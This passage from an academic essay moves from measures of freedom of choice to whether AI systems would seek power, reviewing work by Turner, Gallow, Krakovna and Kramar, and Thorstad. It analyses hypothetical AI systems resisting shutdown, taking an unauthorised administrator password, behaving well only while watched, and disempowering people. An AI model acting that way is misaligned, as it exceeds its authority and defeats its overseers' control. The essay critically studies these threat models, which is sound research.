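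He therefore looks for a ranking based on degrees of difference, but finds that natural versions lead to contradictions. Suppose Ines can take holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and that an option's difference from a menu is its distance from the nearest option on that menu. Assume that all menus with one option offer equal freedom, and that adding the same option to two menus favours the menu it differs from more. If it differs equally from both, whichever menu already offered more freedom still does.

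One menu has only a one-week holiday and another has only a four-week holiday. Adding a three-week holiday to both puts the first menu ahead, since three weeks is further from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday to both then leaves the ranking unchanged, because it is one week from the nearest option on each. The menu of one, two and three weeks therefore offers more freedom than the menu of two, three and four. But if Ines adds the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning puts the menu of two, three and four weeks ahead. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction when he uses the furthest option instead of the nearest.

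The contradiction arises because a single distance leaves out the other options on the menu. Nehring and Puppe, in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), avoid this by looking at attributes. They give each attribute a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

*v*(*S*) = Σ λ(*a*), over every attribute *a* that something in *S* has

An attribute that several members share counts only once. In the example in Nehring and Puppe's chapter *Diversity*, whales and rhinoceroses are mammals and sharks are not. If being a mammal is the only feature that any two of them share, the diversity of a whale and a shark together is the sum of their separate values, and the diversity of a whale and a rhinoceros together is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal".

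We can give a weight of 1 to each of "one or two weeks", "two or three weeks", "three or four weeks", "exactly two weeks" and "exactly three weeks", and a weight of 2 to "exactly one week" and "exactly four weeks". Each holiday on its own is then worth 3. A menu of one and three weeks is worth 6, and a menu of three and four weeks is worth 5. Adding two weeks contributes 1 to the first menu, where it fills a gap, and 2 to the second, where it extends the range. Both menus are then worth 7, so the order in which Ines adds the holidays doesn't matter.

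Suppose "train" and "bus" each have a weight of 10 and every colour has a weight of 1. The village with a train and a blue bus scores 21, and the village with three buses scores 13. Most people would expect this ranking. If each colour had a weight above 5, the village with three buses would score higher.

Those weights amount to a weighting over goals, since each attribute corresponds to a goal that any option with the attribute satisfies. Ines's craving for either steak or fish was such a goal. Nehring and Puppe also show that the diversity values determine the weights uniquely. If a blue bus is worth 11, a red bus 11 and the two together 12, their shared attribute must have a weight of 11 + 11 − 12 = 10. One can also give the sums a decision-theoretic basis and read them as the value of having options. Plain counting is a special case. In *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*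 (Nehring and Puppe, 2003), values add up when every relevant attribute belongs to a single object, and if those objects have equal values, the sum is a count.

Setting the weights is a lot of work because ten options have 1,023 possible attributes, one for every non-empty set of options. The dissimilarities between pairs, of which there are at most 90, are enough to determine the weights only if the relevant attributes fit a suitable structure, such as the nested groups of biological classification. Nehring and Puppe therefore exclude attributes that they consider artificial, such as "weighs an odd number of grams" or "is a mammal or lives in the ocean". These exclusions are reasonable, but leaving out an attribute gives the corresponding goal a weight of zero. Judgements of similarity also depend on which attributes are included. If "lives in the ocean" is included, whales resemble sharks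 as well as rhinoceroses, and which pair is more alike depends on the weights.

### Differences that agents care about

The simplest remedy is to choose the goals first and use them to divide up the outcomes. Two outcomes count as one if they score the same on every goal. Jones and Sugden do this when they suggest that a choice adds little if every reasonable person would be indifferent between the options, and Turner does it by considering only goals that ignore the log.

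This explains why the red bus adds so little, but it makes a count of outcomes sensitive to rare goals. Suppose one person in a million collects photographs of red buses. If her goal is off the list, the three buses are a single outcome. If it is on the list, red buses become a separate outcome and the count goes up by one, as it would if half the population shared her goal. We can avoid this by weighting each goal by how common it is, but those weights are a distribution over goals.

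An evaluator can defend a list without measuring anything. For example, a council deciding whether to pay for a third colour of bus may reasonably ignore the collector. A list used for prediction has to match the goals that agents actually have, and Turner expected the goals we might give artificial agents to be highly structured. His critic thought that weighting goals by simplicity would have the same effect as ruling out the log. Turner wasn't convinced, because many simple goals depend on past actions. The critic replied that very few of the goals that depend on past actions have short descriptions.

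Designers might want some simple goals that mention past actions. For example, the rule "ask before deleting a file" depends on the order of events, so a model that describes only which files remain can't express it.

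## Whether power serves most of the goals an AI system might have

A rule like "ask before deleting a file" also complicates the claim that power serves most of the goals an AI system might have. Suppose an AI system runs a firm's warehouse and finds an administrator's password that the staff haven't given it, which would let it change the firm's other systems. The table gives its chance of success at four possible goals.

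| Goal | Without the password | With the password |
|---|---|---|
| Ship orders on time | 95% | 97% |
| Keep accurate stock records | 90% | 92% |
| Reach a profit target | 50% | 80% |
| Do only what the staff have authorised | 100% | 0% |

People who say that power serves most goals may mean any of several things, which come apart here.

- *Power serves every goal.* The last row makes this false. If the staff had handed over the password, having it would be at least as good for every goal, since the system could leave it unused.
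- *Power serves a majority of goals.* This is true of the list, by three to one. The permutation theorems of Turner and colleagues are claims of this kind, though they count rearrangements of a goal's scores.
- *Power serves goals on average.* This is false, because gains of 2, 2 and 30 points don't make up for a loss of 100. Average success falls by 16.5 points.
- *Power will probably serve the next system that someone builds.* The table can't settle this. If the makers have a 90% chance of producing a system with the last goal, it will probably leave the password alone. If they have a 10% chance, it will probably take it.

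Arguments about the dangers of AI depend on claims about the systems people will actually build, but most of the mathematics concerns majorities of possible goals or averages over them.

### What helps a goal and what an agent pursues

Each row of the table describes a system with one goal. Most agents have several, which is why Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Suppose the warehouse system's goals are to ship on time and to act only with authority. The password adds 2 points on shipping and subtracts 100 on authority, so the system leaves it alone if authority has more than about 2% of the total weight. If the profit target replaces shipping, the password adds 30 points, and the system leaves it alone only if authority has more than about 23% of the weight.

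Arguments for catastrophe need a stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, because its goal is undesirable, but it threatens nobody. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something so highly that the gains within its reach outweighed that loss. In the warehouse, the system would have to put very little weight on authority or gain a great deal from the password, and neither depends on how many goals the password helps with.

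Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent being likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligent agent could acquire power at little cost. He replies that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

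Gallow also thinks that some definitions of "power" make it trivial that power would be useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, more of it is bound to be useful. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will carry them around. What counts as power under this definition also depends on an agent's ends, so if we don't know those ends, we don't know what power would look like for the agent, or whether people would lose any when it gained some. If "power" instead means having more options, the claim that power is useful is no longer trivial and may be false, since more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful.

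The charge is fair, but it weakens the results about menus less. It is nearly trivial that an agent can't lose by having extra options it is free to ignore, but showing that survival or information provides such options takes further argument. Survival didn't provide them for the king in exile who wanted peace.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw, and asks what we could then predict. He calls the agent Sia. Her desires give a score to each *world*, meaning each way things could turn out, and he makes three assumptions about how the scores arise:

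- We expect the same score, on average, for every world.
- A score some distance above that average is as likely as a score equally far below it.
- Learning how Sia scores some worlds tells us nothing about how she scores the others.

His worlds usually include what Sia chose, so receiving a prize after asking for it and receiving the same prize without asking are different worlds, which she may score differently.

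If Sia has just one choice to make, between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between the two expected scores is a weighted sum of the worlds' scores, with weights that add up to zero. Since the scores are independent and symmetric around the same average, this sum is as likely to be positive as negative. In this model, the odds are therefore even when one act gains resources and the other gives them up.

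When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, at least if the outcomes' scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. For example, if she can choose a sure outcome, a coin toss between two others, or an even draw among four others, she chooses the sure outcome about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the draw 29%. This is because the best of several acts usually has an extreme score, while averaging over several outcomes tends to bring an act's score closer to the middle. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, and improving one's own mind may well leave more.

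Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, but can first adopt new desires that would make her pick the first. She can end up in three worlds: keeping her desires and taking the first prize, keeping them and taking the second, or changing them and taking the first. If the scores she gives these worlds come from the same distribution, she changes her desires only a third of the time, when the last world scores highest.

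*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has. This is consistent with Gallow's calculation, in which Sia judges the change beforehand by the desires she has at the time. But it means that an agent whose goals drift without any such decision need not be irrational, so we can't infer from its rationality that its goals will stay the same.

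The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day for ten days, and each day she can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If her scores for the ten prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she takes the first prize only if it is her favourite of the ten, so she waits on the first day 90% of the time.

This bias differs from a wish to survive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. If there are at most three rounds, she has four plans, and three of them begin by playing. A Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan plays in the first round with probability 3/4, whereas an agent that cared only about staying alive would take the safe option at once. The 3/4 figure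 depends on treating survival after no rounds, one round or two as different worlds with unrelated scores.

One reader of an online draft objected that Gallow's models leave out the actions on Bostrom's list. Gathering resources puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which a model of single choices can't show. Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a decision where the biases favor different options.

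Even in Gallow's model, an agent can be very likely to choose control. Suppose Sia can either receive one of four prizes at random, with equal chances, or gain the power to pick one. If she doesn't care how she gets a prize, she prefers to pick whenever she has any preference between the prizes. If picking a prize and drawing it count as different outcomes, and her utilities for all eight outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution, she still chooses the power to pick about 89% of the time. So Gallow's model doesn't refute the idea that most randomly drawn agents want control over what happens to them. But it gives little support to the further idea that they would want to take control away from people. Doing so might reduce the number of choices they face, since dealing with other agents creates choices.

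Chess programmers saw a version of this bias when they gave a program arbitrary scores for the positions it could foresee. Versions that searched further ahead consistently beat versions that searched less far. The versions that searched further preferred moves that left them more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme score. Having more moves available helps a player win at chess, so these versions won more games without any goal of winning. The preference arose because every position was scored separately, and it would have been weak in a program that gave most positions the same score.

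Gallow also proves that if Sia faces *n* acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being her choice. If a system could obey its operators, ignore them or attack them, the model therefore gives attacking them a probability of at least 25%. This is alarming if one believes the model, but it is a poor forecast for a system that people have built for a purpose. Gallow rightly cautions that an act can be more likely than some alternatives and still be unlikely, but the distribution itself is the most doubtful part of the model. He agrees that objections should target the distribution, and asks his critics which one they would use instead.

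### Counting settings instead of goals

Turner and Tadepalli address a different worry, that real systems don't pursue any goal perfectly. They consider a decision procedure with adjustable settings, called parameters, and count the settings. A setting can be a utility function but need not be. In one toy case, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the player in the simplified Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Most settings keep him alive, even though the number isn't a goal.

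"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" calls a procedure *retargetable* from one set of results to another if the same rearrangement turns every setting that produces a result in the first set into one that produces a result in the second. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can begin by moving down, left, right or up, or by jumping. Suppose an agent takes whichever first move has the highest reward. If that move is down, swapping its reward with that of any other move makes the agent choose the other move instead. There are four such swaps, so down is the agent's clear first choice for at most one in five arrangements of the rewards.

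The procedure can also be a whole training process, in which case its setting is the reward function that the designers write and its result is the trained system's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, and that retargetable methods may eventually produce systems that seek power over people. This is plausible, since a useful method can produce whatever behaviour its users reward, and many of the results they could reward require the system to survive and gain resources first.

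Turner and Tadepalli's theorem assumes that rearranging a setting gives a possible setting and that different rearrangements give different settings. It doesn't cover a procedure that always moves down, whatever its setting. It also doesn't naturally cover a system that learns by imitating people, because such a system has no reward to swap and tends to do what the people in its examples did. As with goals, counting settings gives a forecast only if each setting has a probability.

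Designers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the theorems as neutral about designers, because they contain almost no information about who chooses a system's rewards or how. He argues that the most we can learn from them is to apply some judgement when designing artificial agents. Choosing a good reward function may be very hard, but that would have to be shown separately. I think he is right about the theorems taken alone, though good judgement may not help much if a designer can't foresee what a reward will produce.

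Turner came to doubt his earlier treatment of rewards. In May 2023 he added a note to one of his online essays, which had extended the permutation theorems to agents that score whole histories of observations. He called the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems want what people want them to want. His reasons were that reward functions aren't goals and that real systems don't follow optimal policies. Reward mostly serves to update the network during training. When an action earns a high reward, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network to make similar actions more likely, which need not give the network a desire for reward.

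The note leaves the theorems intact, but it undermines the inference from "most reward functions" to "most AI systems". Turner and colleagues had left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Turner thought his paper with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically, and it does hold up better, because a reward function there can be simply an input to training. Experiments can then test whether a training method is retargetable. For example, one could train one simulated walker with a reward for moving right and another with a reward for moving left, and see whether the behaviour reverses.

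### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, allows the goal a system learns to differ from the reward its makers wrote. The system's behaviour in training rules out some goals. The rest form the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the system's trained behaviour is optimal in the states it visited.

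An agent in the video game CoinRun earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level in training. Its behaviour in training fits the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent with the second goal runs past it.

Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained system in a situation it didn't encounter in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the scores of states the system never visited, so swapping scores among those states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If shutting down is best under some goal, swapping its score with that of another new state that the system can reach and keep returning to makes carrying on better. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each orbit inside the set of training-compatible goals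 avoid shutdown. With four, that is at least 80%.

They list the assumptions they would like to see others relax:

- The system learns a goal in training.
- The learned goal is a random draw from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No score is negative.
- The system gives enough weight to later rewards.
- It can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

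The assumption about negative scores matters because this model treats shutdown as a state that the system visits only once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the system can either shut down or move to a room and stay there forever. It collects the room's score at every step, so that score has ten times the total weight of the shutdown score. If both scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, moving to the room is better for 95% of goals. If they are drawn between −1 and 0, shutting down is better for 95%, because the room gives a negative score at every step. Both figures would be 50% if the system stayed in shutdown and collected a score at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model.

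The swap also seems to assume, though this isn't on the list, that the system couldn't have reached the new states during training. If a system behaved optimally and never opened a door it could have opened, that is some evidence that it doesn't give a very high score to anything behind the door. The assumption holds in CoinRun, because the agent can't get from a training level into a test level. It fails for a system that could have seized resources throughout its training, knew this, and didn't. Likewise, if the makers included shutdowns in training and rewarded the system for accepting them, its behaviour limits the score it could give shutdown, and the swap may no longer produce a goal that fits that behaviour.

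The most important assumption is that a system's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Without it, 80% is a share of goals and not a probability for any system. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Countless odd goals fit the training levels, such as reaching the coin in familiar levels and standing still in all others. But when the agent failed, researchers found that it headed for the end of the level as usual, which suggests that training hadn't picked a goal at random, even though it had failed to pick out the intended one.

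### Values that could easily have been different

Thorstad illustrated his objection to permutations with his own unwillingness to rob an old lady, and he states it more exactly in the eight-state world. He imagines an agent that scores shutdown at 3, both states in the left pair at 2, both states in the right pair at 1, and everything else at 0. A patient agent with these values shuts itself down. There are 1,680 distinct ways to distribute the same scores over the eight states, and shutdown is the clear best in only 321 of them (19%).

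Someone could conclude that the agent favours shutdown only by luck. Slightly different training might have given it one of the other arrangements, so if we trained many such agents, we should expect many to resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that the other arrangements may not have been easy to arrive at. An agent with some capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably chosen environments, could not easily have ended up with just any of the 1,680. He thinks a superintelligent agent could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity.

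The strongest reply uses the set of goals compatible with training. Thorstad's upbringing taught him a great deal about robbery, so it's no surprise that his values about it are stable. But designers worry about situations they can't train a system on in advance, such as its first real chance to escape its operators' control. Good behaviour elsewhere may fit several different ways of valuing the outcomes in these new situations. On this reply, the permutations that matter keep the scores of familiar outcomes fixed and swap only those of unfamiliar ones.

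This narrows the objection but doesn't defeat it. People usually judge situations their upbringing never covered by their resemblance to familiar ones. Someone who has learned not to rob people doesn't need a separate lesson about robbing astronauts. If a system values new outcomes by the features they share with old ones, most rearrangements of the new outcomes' scores will be as hard to arrive at as a desire to rob old ladies. The dispute then depends on which features a system has learned to value, and the CoinRun agent had learned to value the wrong one.

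Thorstad's claim about moral learning also needs more support. He points out elsewhere that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that someone could argue that a superintelligent system would understand those judgements without being moved by them, and says only that proponents of this view must make that argument. That seems fair, but Thorstad also owes an argument for his own view, because knowing what people consider wrong isn't the same as caring about it.

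*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an account of how scheming could arise that doesn't depend on counting permutations. A system with misaligned goals of broad scope would behave well only while it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce those goals.

This argument explains how power-seeking goals could survive training, but not why they would become more common than others. A system that behaves well because it wants to help earns the same reward, so training reinforces its goals too. Training would favour power-seeking goals only if systems with those goals earned more reward than the rest, or if training arrived at such goals more often.

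### What trained systems have done

Some experiments show that training can produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where there were many, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. A third, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

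These agents were simple, and their goals were usually close to what their makers had rewarded. The experiments are good evidence that success in training doesn't determine a system's goal, which is where Krakovna and Kramar's argument starts. They are weak evidence about power, because the agent that collected keys didn't value keys as a means to many ends, and none of the three had a chance to gain control over people. Thorstad adds that as systems learn from a wider range of environments, there should be fewer ways for their goals to go wrong.

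Thorstad also tried the language model GPT-4o on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. He told the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living people with tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

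The exchange suggests that a badly worded instruction need not become a system's only goal, which is a difference from the agents with keys and trees. But it is one conversation with one model about an act that almost any text on the subject condemns, and it shows only what the model said it would do. A system that wanted power and understood its situation would give the same answer. It would be more informative to ask about a less obvious trade-off, such as taking a little extra access to get a faster result.

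A good test of a system's preferences about power would have to give the power a drawback. If extra access has no drawback and the system is allowed to use it, accepting it fits nearly every goal, so acceptance reveals almost nothing about the system's goal. In the warehouse, one could vary how much the password would help and record when the system starts to use it. A system that uses it for a gain of 2 points gives its authority less than about 2% of the weight, and one that refuses it at 30 points gives authority more than about 23%. One would also have to repeat the test with the system believing that nobody is watching, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that a system will behave well whenever it expects a penalty. Even then, the results would apply only to the systems tested and their kind of training.

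### Which claims need facts about training

The claims in dispute depend on an agent's goals to different degrees.

| Claim | Distributions over goals for which it holds | Facts about training it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra options that an agent can ignore at no cost never make it worse off | All | None |
| For most rearrangements of any goal, avoiding shutdown is at least as good (in suitable environments) | All, as a count; symmetric ones, as a probability | For a probability, that training treats the rearrangements alike |
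| A random agent leans towards choices that lead to more choices | Those with independent scores, other things being equal | That a system's scores for different futures are largely unrelated |
| A trained system will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation | Even draws from the goals that fit its training | Which of those goals training tends to produce |
| A trained system will probably seek enough power to disempower people | None of those above, without further assumptions | Its likely goals, how much it cares about harm to people, and what it could gain |

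Someone can worry about AI without accepting the last claim. Tarsney sets out an argument that requires only a default tendency to seek power and doubt about whether training has removed it before a system's release. He isn't sure how much weight to give the argument, partly because such tendencies may not be hard to remove. But the argument requires much less than showing that a system will probably seek power. If the warehouse's owners thought there was a 5% chance that their system gave no weight to its authority, they would have enough reason to lock the password away, even if the system's most likely goal was harmless.
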